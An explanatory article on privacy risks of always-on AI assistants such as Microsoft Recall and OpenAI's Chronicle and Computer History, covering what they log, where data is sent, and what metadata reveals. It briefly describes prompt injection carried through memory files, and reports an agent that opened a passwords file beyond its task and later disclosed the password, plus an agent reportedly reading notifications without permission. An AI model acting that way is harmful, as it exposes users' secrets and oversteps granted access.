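# Privacy risks of AI assistants that continuously record activity on a device

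## What is an always-on AI assistant, and why does it watch what people do?

An always-on AI assistant is a program that records what a person does on a computer or phone, in the background and without being asked, so that it can later use the record to answer questions or carry out tasks. Suppose someone comes back from a break and types "open the document from before lunch". The request gives no file name or folder, so a program without a record could not identify the document. An always-on assistant can open the right file because it recorded that a spreadsheet came to the front of the screen at 11:40, a browser replaced it at 12:15, and nothing happened after 12:30. This time-stamped record is called an activity log. Each entry in it is an event, such as opening a file, visiting a page, typing a search or switching applications.

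*Using your computer and browser*, OpenAI's guide to the desktop version of the chatbot ChatGPT, includes the sample request "Find the planning document I was working on yesterday." OpenAI says the feature that handles such requests can draw only on activity it has captured. Users can't know in advance which document they will have trouble finding, so the software has to be recording already, and it has to record a lot of activity that will never matter.

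Several familiar products resemble an always-on assistant but don't watch continuously. A plain chatbot has only what the user types or attaches, plus, in some versions, what the user told it in earlier conversations. An agent (a model that carries out a task in several steps) may look at the screen, but only during the task. ChatGPT, for instance, can open a spreadsheet and find the categories that are over budget. OpenAI also offers a one-off capture, in which the user presses two keys to attach the front window to a chat. Users can easily miss the difference between an agent and an always-on recorder when installing the software, because on a Mac an agent that looks at the screen needs the same two permissions, Screen Recording and Accessibility, that OpenAI's first always-on recorder needed.

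A voice assistant keeps its microphone on, but only a small program runs all the time. It compares incoming sound with a wake word such as "Alexa", and the assistant handles a request only after a match. *Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026), a survey of systems that act before anyone asks, lists wake-word detection among the jobs that can run entirely on the device. This kind of voice assistant can play a song on request, but unlike an assistant that continuously records activity, it has no record of what the household did earlier in the day.

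"Always-on" can also describe an agent that keeps working towards a goal between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) use the term this way for "dots", agents introduced on 29 September 2026 that each have their own computer in the cloud. In the sense that matters for privacy, an always-on assistant is one that records continuously, whether or not it has any work to do. One product can do both, and people may then disagree about what they agreed to. *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports such a dispute over Muse, an agent that Meta launched in September 2026. The columnist Jason Aten wrote that Muse had watched notifications on his Mac, including messages, though he had not granted that access. A Meta spokesperson replied that the integration is "entirely opt-in". On 2 October, Apple said it would add controls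 to the Mac because agents were reaching mail, messages and browsing history without users' "full knowledge and understanding".

### The makers' case

A language model begins a new conversation with very little information about the user, so people who use one for work keep retyping the same background. *Chronicle*, OpenAI's documentation for that first recorder, gives the recorder's aim as reducing "the amount of context you have to restate". If a user asks why "this" keeps failing, the assistant can use the record to work out what "this" refers to. When the original file, discussion thread or dashboard is a better source than the record, the assistant uses the record to find it and then reads it directly.

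A second benefit is finding lost work, which the makers advertise most. According to 9to5Mac's *ChatGPT for Mac adds opt-in Computer History feature, replacing Chronicle*, users of OpenAI's current recorder can ask what they were doing before a break, look for a document they viewed recently, or get a summary of the day. The assistant may also detect that someone repeats the same steps every week and suggest automating them. MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* describes this as the most interesting promise, arguing that most automations never get built because stopping to build one interrupts the work.

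The most ambitious claim is that the assistant can help before anyone asks. Lee argues that because conventional software is reactive, people have to notice their own needs, put them into words and choose when to ask, and some help is useful only if it comes earlier. Lee adds that a system that predicts a need must still judge whether an interruption would be welcome and safe, and a longer log is not enough to determine that.

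Less of this requires continuous recording than the makers' descriptions suggest. A user who wants help with an error message can share that one window. A user who wants an automation can demonstrate it. In June 2026, OpenAI released Record & Replay, a tool that turns a workflow the user performs once into a reusable skill (OpenAI, *ChatGPT Business*, 2026). Both methods capture a few minutes that the user chose. Neither helps with needs the user did not foresee, such as finding a document they had open before lunch. Lists of recent files and browser histories already meet part of that need, but they do not connect the file with the web page and the conversation that went with it.

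There is little evidence so far that the benefits are real, and the two accounts here are personal impressions, not measurements. The MacStories reviewer, who had used the feature for a few hours, got concise, correct answers about the day's work and a conversation with a colleague, but warned that "a few contrived examples" would not reveal the feature's true value or limits. Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* says its writer owns several computers that can run Microsoft's equivalent but had yet to meet a situation that called for it.

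The makers' case for these assistants also sets no clear limit on how much data they should collect. Privacy International's *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust* (2025) observes that these services become more useful with more data, better data and more connected applications. If an assistant's value depends on context, every excluded application makes it slightly less useful, and its maker always has a reason to ask for access to another.

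### From Recall to Computer History

Microsoft brought the idea to a mass audience in May 2024, when it announced Recall, a Windows feature that takes snapshots (stored images of the screen, usually with their text extracted) every few seconds and lets the user search them. Microsoft compared it to "photographic memory". Security researchers objected to the way Recall stored its data, and in June the company postponed its release. In September 2024 Microsoft described a redesigned version that was off by default and encrypted the snapshots, and it released Recall in April 2025.

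OpenAI followed on 20 April 2026 with Chronicle, as reported in Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex, a Recall-like memory feature for developers* (2026). Chronicle was an experimental add-on for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, and also relied on images of the screen. OpenAI offered it only to Pro subscribers with a Mac, and not in the EU, the UK or Switzerland.

It lasted less than four months. On 13 August 2026 OpenAI replaced it with Computer History, which records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between applications instead of taking screenshots. It collects these through the accessibility interface, the part of the operating system that exposes on-screen text and controls to tools such as screen readers. Computer History is off by default, and in company accounts an administrator must allow it before employees can turn it on. At launch it too was unavailable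 in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, but OpenAI extended it to them on 20 August. OpenAI said in its launch message, which Windows Central reproduced, that ChatGPT could "learn from everything you do on your computer", but users choose which applications and sites to include, and the software leaves out private browsing.

The companies that make operating systems are building assistants too. In April 2025, Privacy International named Siri and Google's Gemini among the assistants that would have deep access to people's apps and accounts. By August 2026, Apple had a new Siri app for macOS Golden Gate, and the MacStories reviewer found its answers about recent work not too different from ChatGPT's. On an iPhone or an Android phone, the same company can supply the assistant and write the permission rules that restrain it, and Privacy International expects such a company to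 be tempted to remove the friction of asking for permission. An assistant is always-on if it keeps a record between requests, rather than reading the screen only when its user summons it.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would like to see an assistant that "watches every meeting you're in, records every call" and has "perfect context of your whole life", according to *Next‑gen ChatGPT to constantly watch users' screens, meetings for context-sensitive assistance* (2026), a 19 August report by the Indian news agency IANS. He was speaking to Cory Levy, founder of the start-up programme Z Fellows, and gave the example of a founder writing a sales email while the assistant suggests changes based on the customer's history and past conversations. Asked when such an assistant might become practically useful, Altman estimated "sometime in the next six months", according to Free Press Journal's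 *Sam Altman says ChatGPT could track computer activity, meetings within six months*. The IANS report opens by saying that such a product could appear within six months, which is probably too strong. Altman conceded that constant monitoring could raise worries about surveillance, and answered that users would control what the assistant can access.

Computer History records no sound, so it falls well short of the assistant that Altman described. OpenAI has released other parts of that assistant as separate plugins. One, released in August 2026, reads and searches a Mac user's text messages. Another, released in September, takes notes in meetings and deletes the audio once the notes are ready.

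### Metadata and content

Metadata is data about an activity, such as the name of a file, the address of a page, the time and the duration. Content is the text of the document or message itself. An assistant can find a document the user had open before lunch from metadata alone, using its name, its location and the time, but it needs the content to summarise the document.

A log without screenshots can still reveal what someone is working on. Makers sometimes present this kind of log as more modest, and it does leave out pictures of the screen, which would capture a letter along with its title. But a log that includes typing also holds content, and even names can be revealing. A file called "resignation letter final" gives away a good deal unopened, and the address of a results page often contains the search itself. The MacStories reviewer published part of one entry from the Computer History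 log. The excerpt names the article in progress, the screenshot waiting for upload, and a colleague whose Messages conversation was "briefly active", without quoting the article or the messages.

### On the device and on a company's servers

A log can be stored in one place and processed in another, so a promise about one location can mislead people about the other. Lee describes a range of places where processing can happen, from the device itself, through a phone acting as a hub and nearby local servers, to a distant data centre. Processing data farther from the device generally provides more computing power but less of the privacy that comes from keeping data close. The most capable large language models need more computing power than a laptop has, which favours the more distant options.

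Microsoft says that Recall stores its snapshots on the PC and shares none of them with the company. Computer History stores its log of events on the Mac for a limited time and sends the events to OpenAI's servers, where a model summarizes them in text files called memory files. These are saved on the Mac for the assistant to read later as context. When answering a question requires them, the relevant parts are sent to OpenAI with the question. Information about the user's day therefore leaves the Mac both when the memory files are written and when they are used. OpenAI says that it does not keep the events after processing them or train models on them.

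A maker can also change where the processing happens after selling a device. Privacy International cites Amazon, which used to let owners of its Echo speakers stop the devices from sending data to the company. Amazon withdrew the option, saying that its new generative features rely on the processing power of its cloud.

### Privacy as a fit between information and setting

Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of information technology, proposed in 2004 that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting in which it arose. She called this account contextual integrity. It suits an activity log better than defining privacy as secrecy or as the user's control over data, because a log consists largely of things that were never secret and that often concern other people. A description of a flow specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what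 kind of information it is, and on what terms it passes. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness has lost no privacy. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the same information reaches a new recipient on different terms, which violates the norms of medicine.

The account helps explain a concern that Privacy International illustrates with a music playlist. A streaming service may have a record that someone plays a list titled "depressing songs". An assistant can combine that with the text messages the person has just received, and who sent them, to infer the person's mood and its cause. Each piece of information was appropriate in its original setting. Combining them makes the assistant useful, but may also breach the person's privacy.

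It is harder to say whether a log violates privacy when it never leaves the device and only its owner reads it, because arguably no information has gone to anyone else. But the terms on which the owner received the information still matter. Privacy International reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont examined Recall in April 2025 and found that it captured disappearing messages. The sender of such a message shares it on the understanding that it will vanish. A stored copy breaks that understanding even if only the recipient ever sees it. The recipient's consent to the recording doesn't change this, because the terms were partly the sender's.

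A common objection to contextual integrity is that it favours whatever people are already used to, which makes it a poor way to judge new technology. Nissenbaum accepts that existing norms get the benefit of the doubt, but allows a new flow of information to displace them if it serves the purposes of the setting better. The assistant makers' case could be read this way, as a claim that work goes better when the assistant has the context. That may be true of a programmer's files, but the makers would need a separate argument for recording a chat with a friend or a message to a doctor. An always-on assistant that covers all three applications records their activity in the same log.

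## What does the assistant record, and where does the record go?

OpenAI's recorders keep a raw record of the user's activity, either a stream of events or a series of screenshots, and a language model writes memory files from it. The raw record is far more detailed, but the memory files are kept longer and sent to more places. Microsoft's Recall has no memory files and works from its snapshots and a search index, so its data passes through fewer steps.

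### What an entry looks like

The person who came back from a break and wanted the document from before lunch might have left a log like this invented one.

| Time | Event | What the log holds |
|---|---|---|
| 11:40:07 | Application switch | Excel replaces Mail at the front of the screen |
| 11:40:09 | File opened | `/Users/dana/Clients/Harlow/Budget draft 3.xlsx` |
| 12:15:31 | Application switch | Safari replaces Excel |
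| 12:15:48 | Search typed | `search?q=notice+period+fixed+term+contract` |
| 12:16:20 | Page visited | The page's address, and its title, "Ending a fixed-term contract early" |

A log records a file by its name, which is what the title bar shows, or by its path, which also lists the folders that lead to the file. On a Mac, the path of a document in the user's own folders normally begins with the account name. The second line of the table therefore contains a first name and a client as well as a budget.

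A web page has an address and a title. When the address is only a string of numbers, the title is more informative. A search can appear in the log twice, once as typing in the search box and again in the address of the results page. Software that ignored typing but logged addresses would still record most searches.

The least detailed entry is an application switch, which records only the application's name and the time. Two switches in a row show how long an application was in the foreground (e.g. 35 minutes and 24 seconds for Excel), and a long gap with no events suggests that the user has left the desk.

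Simple software is enough to record activity on a computer. ActivityWatch, a free open-source time tracker, uses several small programs called watchers. One records the active application and its window title, another records whether anyone has recently used the keyboard or mouse, and an optional browser extension records the address and title of the current tab. Every entry has a start time, a duration and the data itself. If nothing has changed since the last check, ActivityWatch extends the existing entry instead of adding a new one, so an uninterrupted hour in one document produces a single entry. The log stays in a database on the user's computer, and no language model processes it unless someone connects one.

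### Events read through the accessibility interface

Computer History collects much more than window titles, because it uses an interface that Apple built for people who cannot see the screen. Applications give macOS a tree of the elements in each window, including the labels of buttons, the text of paragraphs and the contents of fields. A screen reader reads this tree aloud. Any other program with the user's permission can read the same tree and have macOS notify it when something changes. The interface is thorough because an application that left its text out would be useless to a blind user, and an assistant that reads the tree gets the same detail.

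*Dear diary* (10 September 2026), the security company Kaspersky's guide to the feature, lists what the software records: window titles, blocks of text, image captions in the browser, the names of controls a user clicks, and text in a field as the user types it. The software records text but no images or sound, so if someone watches a video, it captures the window title, the name of the site and the description under the video. If someone looks through photographs, it captures the file and folder names. For a video call, it captures only the title of the meeting window, unless live captions are on, in which case it can also record what people said. It does not read password fields that show dots in place of characters.

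The events then pass through four stages.

1. The ChatGPT app writes them to files in its own protected storage area on the Mac, which other applications need specific permission to open. They stay there for up to 48 hours.
2. Every so often the app starts a Codex session that the user does not see, in which a model on OpenAI's servers groups related events and summarises them.
3. The app saves the summary on the Mac as a memory file, in plain text, inside a folder called `skysight` in the user's home directory. According to Kaspersky, any application on the Mac can open this folder.
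4. The assistant adds text from the relevant memory files to later prompts.

The record therefore moves to a less protected place on the Mac just as it becomes short and easy to read.

Kaspersky also reports that two hours of normal use produced around 3,500 events. It credits the figure to digital forensics researchers and links to a post on the social network X by a user called r3nzsec. *About the Author*, a page on the website of the Mac forensic tool IRFlow Timeline, identifies the tool's developer as Renzon, an investigator who has worked for Unit 42, the incident-response group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The figure therefore comes from a practitioner's test of one short stretch of use, not a published study, and is best taken as an order of magnitude. It works out to about 29 events a minute, or one every two seconds, and would reach 14,000 over an eight-hour day. People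 don't open files or switch applications that often, so most of the entries must record smaller events, such as single clicks, bursts of typing and changes in the text on the screen.

### Is typed text recorded word for word?

Published accounts disagree about whether the assistant records exactly what the user types. *Computer History* (2026), an independent blog post for programmers, lists typing among the captured events but describes it as "summarised structurally, not verbatim". The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, contradicts this.

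OpenAI's descriptions are closer to the second account, although they do not use the word "verbatim". 9to5Mac, reporting on the company's documentation, lists typing among the recorded events without qualification. *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS* (Tarre, 2026) adds "context exposed through the macOS accessibility system", which Notebookcheck describes as "text and context". OpenAI's release notes list things the feature does not record, and typed text is not among them.

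The memory file that MacStories printed in August 2026 is better evidence. It describes the user refining the part of an article that explains how Computer History differs from Chronicle, and adding a practical description of what the feature records. Window titles and clicks could not have revealed which part of the article the writer was working on, so the model must have had some of the draft itself. It may have got the text from the displayed note rather than from the typing, but the difference hardly matters to the writer, because anything typed into a note also appears in it.

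The raw events most likely contain the typed words and the memory file paraphrases them, which would also explain the disagreement. *Computer History* says that the memory files contain structural traces and no verbatim content, which fits the printed example, and it may have applied the same description to the events that go into them. Anyone deciding whether to turn the feature on should assume that OpenAI's servers receive what they type in the applications they include. If the software reads a field during typing, as Kaspersky describes, it could also capture a sentence that the user deletes before sending.

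### What the model wrote about ten minutes

The printed file covers ten minutes of a morning's work on the review itself. It opens with labelled fields for a title, a description and a list of the applications used. A prose summary follows, then a list of details under the heading "Important non-obvious context about the user", then a longer, step-by-step account of the ten minutes. The file is a little under 700 words long.

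The published part contains three of the four kinds of entry: file names, a web page, and applications with some of the times. One file was a note called `computer history.md`. Another was a screenshot waiting for upload, whose name began with CleanShot, the program that made it, and the date, 14 August 2026. The web page was OpenAI's documentation, open in Safari. The times include a visit to ChatGPT's settings at around 10:08 UTC. The published part contains no searches, but it does give the full name of the colleague in the Messages conversation, Federico Viticci.

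MacStories' example also contains details that no single event could have supplied. The file records that the reviewer had queued the screenshot but that the model had not seen the upload finish within the ten minutes. It also includes a guess about purpose, that the visit to the settings was "likely related to the same Computer History article context". The guess was reasonable, but it appears in the same list as the file names, and an assistant that reads the list weeks later has only the word "likely" to distinguish the guess from what was observed.

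At the rate in the forensic test, ten minutes would produce about 290 events, which the model would condense into two pages of prose. It writes a new file for every ten minutes that the user is active. If each file were as long as this one, eight hours of activity would produce 48 files and more than 30,000 words. The reviewer also describes dozens of entries by the end of a day. The summaries are shorter than the events, but together they still form a long record of one person's day, and they are much easier to read.

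The sample file in *Computer History* shows a programmer editing a source file for about 22 minutes, mostly inside one named function, then running tests and opening a numbered page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The post doesn't say where the sample came from, so it may be an illustration and not a real file, but it matches the format that MacStories found.

### Pictures of the screen

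Chronicle created the same kind of memory file from screenshots. It saved the screenshots to a temporary folder on the Mac and, while running, deleted those older than six hours. It periodically started a Codex session with access to the recent screenshots. According to OpenAI's documentation, this session could process selected frames, text extracted from them, timing information, and "local file paths for the relevant time window". This processing happened on OpenAI's servers. The resulting memory files were stored unencrypted on the Mac, where the user could read or edit them.

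The file paths are surprising because a screenshot seldom shows one. A title bar gives a document's name but usually leaves out the folders. Chronicle may have obtained the paths through the accessibility interface, which it also needed permission to use and which, on a Mac, has an attribute for the location of the document open in a window. However, the phrase is ambiguous and could refer to the places where Chronicle stored its own captures. If it refers to the user's documents, Chronicle was also collecting metadata that its screenshots did not contain.

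By default, Chronicle used the same model as the rest of the user's Codex memories, and the user could choose another in a settings file. Its background sessions used up the subscriber's allowance quickly, and OpenAI warned people about this before they turned the feature on.

Recall also starts from images, but the images stay on the PC. In its September 2024 account of the redesigned version, Microsoft described two stores. The first holds the snapshots, the time of each, the text of the title bar, how long the application had been in use and, if the application supplies one, a link back to the item on the screen. The second is an index for searching by meaning. A model on the PC turns each image and the text in it into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that similar things get similar numbers. When the user types a description, the software turns that into a vector as well and shows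 the snapshots whose vectors are nearest to it. Microsoft encrypts both stores.

The model in Recall therefore produces no human-readable text, and searching Recall sends nothing to a language model on a server. Text from a snapshot can still leave the PC through the user's own actions, such as selecting a phrase in an old snapshot and searching the web for it. Recall keeps a fuller raw record than Computer History, but the record leaves the machine at fewer points.

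### Pages seen by an AI browser

A browser can identify what its user is reading without screenshots or the accessibility interface, because it has already downloaded the page. OpenAI's browser, Atlas, made use of this until its retirement, which OpenAI announced in July 2026 and scheduled for 9 August.

OpenAI's Atlas browser had an optional feature called browser memories. According to *ChatGPT Atlas*, the company's guide to the browser's privacy settings, the browser sent the contents of pages to OpenAI's servers as the user browsed, and a model summarised them there. Filters were meant to keep out things such as identity numbers and medical records. OpenAI deleted the page contents straight after summarising them, and deleted the summaries within seven days. In the meantime, it used the summaries to update the memories, which were the only part the user could see.

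OpenAI gave invented examples of such memories. In one, the user is planning a trip to Big Sur and has consulted the local chamber of commerce, a hiking site and several resorts. In another, the user "regularly browses" two named shops for specialty tea. Computer History writes a different kind of entry. MacStories' file records what happened between two points in time, whereas a browser memory is an undated, ongoing description of a person that states their habits directly.

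Two settings besides browser memories also let browsing data reach OpenAI. One, on by default, let the browser send diagnostic logs, which could include the addresses of publicly known pages. The other, off by default, let OpenAI train models on the pages themselves. If a user declined browser memories, the browser could therefore still send diagnostic logs unless the user turned that setting off too.

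Atlas also let people with macOS 26 generate the summaries on their Mac, without sending the page contents to the servers. So a personal computer can do the summarising, at least for web pages. It is less clear whether a model small enough for a laptop could make sense of thousands of clicks and fragments of text from a dozen applications.

### When the text returns in a prompt

The assistant uses memory files when it answers questions and, according to Kaspersky, when certain automated features run. *Computer History* notes that Codex already had a memory of its past sessions, so the new files add a record of work the user did without it, such as browsing or editing in another program. The post also warns programmers not to rely on the files for anything important, because the assistant may not consult them every time. Fixed instructions belong in a file that Codex reads at the start of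 every session.

The reviewer at MacStories asked Codex to send a draft of the story to Federico, without giving a file name or surname. Codex found the right document and put it into the right conversation in Messages.

Different rules apply to the text once it enters a conversation. OpenAI says that it does not train on the memory files themselves, but Kaspersky notes that OpenAI stores any summary the assistant pulls into a conversation under the same terms as the rest of the chat. The Next Web adds that such a chat may become training data, depending on the user's settings. OpenAI said the same of Chronicle's memories, and Atlas treated browser memories the same way. A paragraph that names a colleague can therefore sit on a Mac, outside OpenAI's reach, until the user asks what happened that morning, and then become part of a chat that OpenAI stores and may train on. The user then has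 to check the chat settings, which are separate from the Computer History settings, to know what OpenAI may do with the paragraph.

The same route can carry text that the user never wrote, including instructions on a web page aimed at a language model. The model may follow them, an attack known as prompt injection. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT’s new feature could give infostealers a map of your Mac activity* quotes OpenAI's warning about this risk from malicious websites that the user visits. *Computer History* explains that instructions captured in a log may pass into a memory file and take effect when the assistant reads that file later. An assistant without a log would encounter them only while working on the page.

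### A research system with the same steps

Companies do not publish the events their products collect or the instructions they give the summarising model, but academic papers give some idea of how such systems work. In *Proactive Agent*, Lu, Yang, Qian and colleagues (2024) needed records of computer use to build an assistant that offers help before anyone asks. They built a recorder on top of ActivityWatch that captured keyboard and mouse use, web pages visited and activity in programming tools. They merged the raw entries into longer segments and had a language model turn the segments into plain descriptions. Computer History does something similar two years later, which suggests that the design has more to do with how language models work than with any one company, because the models handle a paragraph about the last ten minutes better than several hundred lines of coordinates and timestamps.

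The researchers then had models propose tasks from these descriptions, and human annotators marked whether they would accept each one. They used these judgements to train a second model to predict whether a person would welcome an offer. They also generated further sequences of events, and the resulting dataset, ProactiveBench, contains 6,790. After training on it, their best model scored 66.47% on F1, higher than every other model they compared. F1 combines the share of offers that were welcome with the share of real needs that the model noticed. If the two shares were equal, about a third of the offers would have been unwelcome and about a third of the needs would have gone unnoticed.

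Those figures are for models from 2024, and later research has mainly widened the range of data the assistant takes in. *ContextAgent* (Yang et al., 2025) replaces the log of computer activity with video and sound from devices the user wears, together with a profile drawn from past data. The system uses these to decide whether help is needed and which of twenty tools to call. In tests on 1,000 examples from nine everyday situations, it judged when to step in up to 8.5% more accurately than the systems it was compared with. A recorder of this type captures the people around the user directly, not only when their names appear in a window.

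## What can be inferred from file names, URLs, search queries and application switches?

A few lines of an activity log can point to a pregnancy, a lost job and a person's name, even if the log holds no text from any document, message or page. In the invented example below, the recorder stores only file and application names, URLs, searches and times, which is less than Computer History collects.

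| Time | Event | What the entry reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | File opened: `Severance_offer_R_Khan_v2.docx` | An employer is offering R. Khan money to leave a job |
| 09:06 | Search typed: "severance pay if pregnant" | The user wants to know how pregnancy affects severance pay |
| 09:07 | Page visited: a clinic's page with `/prenatal/first-visit` in its URL | The user looked up a first pregnancy appointment |
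| 09:15 | Switch to a messaging app for four minutes | The user probably read or wrote messages |
| 09:19 | Page visited: a job site | The user may want a new job |
| 12:01–12:48 | No activity | The user was probably away from the computer |

Read together, the entries suggest that the user is R. Khan, who is pregnant and about to lose a job, and that Khan told someone about it at 09:15 and then started looking for other work. Each of these conclusions is a sensitive inference, meaning that it concerns health, money or similar matters and does not appear in the data itself. The inferences depend heavily on timing. If three weeks had separated the search from the visit to the clinic's page, there would be less reason to connect them.

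The same six entries also fit a user who works in human resources. This person could have drafted the offer, learned that Khan is pregnant, checked whether that changes the amount, asked a manager about it, and gone to the job site to advertise the position. The clinic's page fits less well, but an HR officer might open it to see how much time off a first visit takes. If this explanation is correct, the log reveals the pregnancy of a bystander, someone whose data was recorded in another person's log without their consent, and every conclusion about the user's own health and job is false.

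### File names

People name files so that they can find them again, so a good file name is a short summary by someone who knows the contents. "Severance_offer_R_Khan_v2" gives the type of document and the person it concerns, and "v2" suggests that an earlier offer was revised, perhaps after Khan objected to it. A file called `Document1` would reveal almost nothing, so the exposure depends on how descriptive the user's file names are.

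File names can also lead software to the most sensitive material. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), a test of what AI agents read during tasks, describes an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 that was asked only to email a project update to a colleague. The agent opened a file called `private_server_information_and_passwords.json` only because of its name, and so obtained an administrator password. It left the password out of its main answer but gave it word for word in reply to a follow-up question.

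Radway, Robert and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data*, deliberately used names in a similar way. They built a phone app that sends a volunteer's data to a language model, which then guesses at sensitive facts about the person. The app could upload only ten photos from each phone, so it picked those most likely to be revealing, partly by looking for folders with words like "private" or "secret" in their names. The researchers also kept the organisation field from the contact list, because people often use it to note candidly how they know someone, as in "John Smith, Tinder", expecting no one else to read it.

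### URLs

A URL contains a domain, which identifies the site, and usually a path, which identifies the page. A clinic's domain alone would show that the user visited the clinic's website, possibly to check its opening hours. The path `/prenatal/first-visit` would also show that the page was about prenatal care, and suggests that the appointment has not happened yet.

A list of visited domains, if long enough, can reveal what a user asked about and some of their personal traits. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, studied programs that answer a question by visiting websites on the user's behalf. They examined what an internet provider could learn from the traffic without seeing the question, the full URLs or the pages. From the sequence and timing of the sites, a language model recovered over 73% of what the prompts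 were about, by the researchers' own measure of similarity. With several sessions from the same user, it recovered up to 19 of 32 personal traits. The attack remained effective when the observer could see only 60% of the sites.

These figures do not apply directly to a person's browsing. A research agent visits 70 to 140 domains in quick succession to answer one question. The traits also belonged to invented personas, whose behaviour may be more consistent than real people's. But an activity log also contains full URLs, which the provider in this experiment could not see.

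The URL of a social media profile usually includes the username. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave language models only the usernames of 48 artificial accounts on X and 1,384 survey participants, and let the models search the web. The models found the profiles and predicted the owners' demographic traits with what the researchers call reasonable accuracy, though possibly with gender and political biases against accounts that had posted little. A username in a log can therefore help identify a person and lead to what that person has published elsewhere.

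A URL can also contain an access token, a long random string that lets anyone who has the link open a shared document or reset a password. Until the token expires, anyone who can read the log can open the content that the log left out, without having to infer it.

### Search queries

People ask search engines questions that they have not asked anyone they know. The search at 09:06 connects a dispute about work with a possible pregnancy, which the user may not yet have mentioned to an employer or a partner. The word "if" in the query makes it unclear whether there is a pregnancy.

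A series of searches can reveal something the searcher does not yet know. In *Screening for Pancreatic Adenocarcinoma Using Signals From Web Search Logs*, Paparrizos, White and Horvitz (2016) tried to use Bing search logs to detect pancreatic cancer, which doctors often find too late to treat. They began with 9.2 million people who had searched for the disease or its symptoms between October 2013 and May 2015. They excluded people who searched about health so often that they probably worked in medicine, and people with too little search history, leaving 6.4 million.

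The logs contained no medical records, so the researchers used first-person searches such as "I was told I have pancreatic cancer, what to expect" as a substitute for a diagnosis. They found 1,072 people who had looked up symptoms and later made such a search, and compared them with about three million who had looked up symptoms but never the cancer. They trained a statistical model to distinguish the two groups using searches made at least a week before the first-person search. The model identified 5% to 15% of the cases while wrongly flagging between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 of the other people.

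Among the 337 cases with a long enough history, the model at its strictest setting found 7.1% one week ahead and still found 6.5% at 21 weeks. The order of searches also mattered, so looking at each one separately would have missed some of the evidence. A search for back pain counted as evidence against the cancer, presumably because back pain is so common, but a search for back pain followed by one for yellowing skin or eyes counted as evidence for it.

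The main weakness is that a first-person search does not confirm a diagnosis, though people's later searches suggest that most of these searches were genuine. In the following weeks, more than 40% of the presumed patients looked up treatments, often by technical names, compared with 0.5% of the comparison group at any time. The researchers would have classed "severance pay if pregnant" as exploratory rather than first-person, because a person might type it for many reasons.

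### Switches and gaps

A few weeks of application switches show when someone starts work, how long they stay with a task and when they usually stop. In the invented log, the user switches to the messaging app eight minutes after visiting the clinic's page. The timing suggests that they were telling someone the news, but the entry would be the same if they were discussing where to have lunch.

The gap at the end of the invented log copies a real one in *ChatGPT 能监控电脑了，体验过后我决定让他多看两眼* (2026), a test of Computer History by the Chinese technology site ifanr. In August 2026 the reviewer asked the assistant what he had been doing before his lunch break, without saying when the break was. The assistant found no activity between about 12:01 and 12:48, when he resumed editing a document, and inferred that he had been at lunch. It then used his switches between the document, web pages and several AI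 agents to work out how far he had got with the article, and compared the draft with an outline in another file to see what was missing.

This was an easy case because the question already implied a lunch break, so the assistant only had to find a gap of the right length at the right time of day. A meeting or a long phone call would leave the same gap. In the invented log, the gap comes three hours after the clinic's page, so it could also be the first visit to the clinic. ifanr reports OpenAI's warning that the model may infer wrongly.

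In another part of the test, the assistant used the time of a visit to find a post that Computer History had not kept. The reviewer had closed the post, which was on the social network Xiaohongshu, and forgotten the name of the shop it mentioned. The assistant used the log to find out roughly when he had been on the site, looked up that period in the Chrome browser's history, and went back to the page.

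Researchers have also used these patterns to predict mood and personality. *Mood Prediction of Patients With Mood Disorders by Machine Learning* summarises a study by LiKamWa and colleagues that recorded the calls, messages, app use, browser history and location of 32 people for two months. A general model predicted mood with 66% accuracy, and models fitted to each person reached 93%. An assistant that runs for months on one person's computer is well placed to fit a personal model of this kind. However, a study of 32 people is too small to show how well such models would work for other people.

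Clemens Stachl and colleagues (2020) predicted personality traits from the way people used their phones. Such predictions are much better for groups than for individuals. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, Facebook "likes" predicted people's scores on the five standard personality traits with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43, and studies of phone calls found similar correlations. A correlation of 0.40 means the prediction accounts for only 16% of the variation between people (0.40 squared). An advertiser trying to reach a million outgoing people could make good use of that, but an employer would learn very little about whether one applicant is outgoing.

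More recent work is similarly cautious. *Digital Phenotyping of Lifestyle Profiles and Mental Well-Being in German Adults*, published in September 2026, grouped people by their daily patterns in 14 days of recorded phone use and compared the groups' well-being. It reports associations and does not try to establish that the way people use their phones causes better or worse health.

### "Just metadata"

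Politicians have often defended the collection of metadata by arguing that it leaves out what people say. In 2013, after the public learned that the US National Security Agency was collecting telephone records in bulk, President Obama said the agency was "not looking at content", and Senator Dianne Feinstein told reporters that the records were "just metadata".

*MetaPhone: The Sensitivity of Telephone Metadata* (Mayer and Mutchler, 2014) tested this defence on 546 volunteers who installed an app that submitted their call logs. The volunteers had contacted 33,688 different numbers, and the researchers matched 18% of these to names using public directories. These matches showed that 57% of the volunteers had phoned a health service, 8% a mental health or family service and 2% a cardiologist. The researchers also guessed each person's religion from the religious organisation they called most.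 They were right about 11 of the 15 people whose religion they could check on Facebook, but that group is too small to give a reliable rate.

Series of calls revealed more than single calls. One volunteer spoke at length with cardiologists, briefly with a medical laboratory, and repeatedly called a reporting line for a device that monitors an irregular heartbeat. Another called a shop that specialises in AR semi-automatic rifles and then the customer service line of a company that makes them. Public sources confirmed the first volunteer's heart condition and the second's gun ownership. A third volunteer called a home improvement store, locksmiths, a hydroponics dealer and a shop selling cannabis accessories within three weeks. The researchers did not contact this volunteer about the calls.

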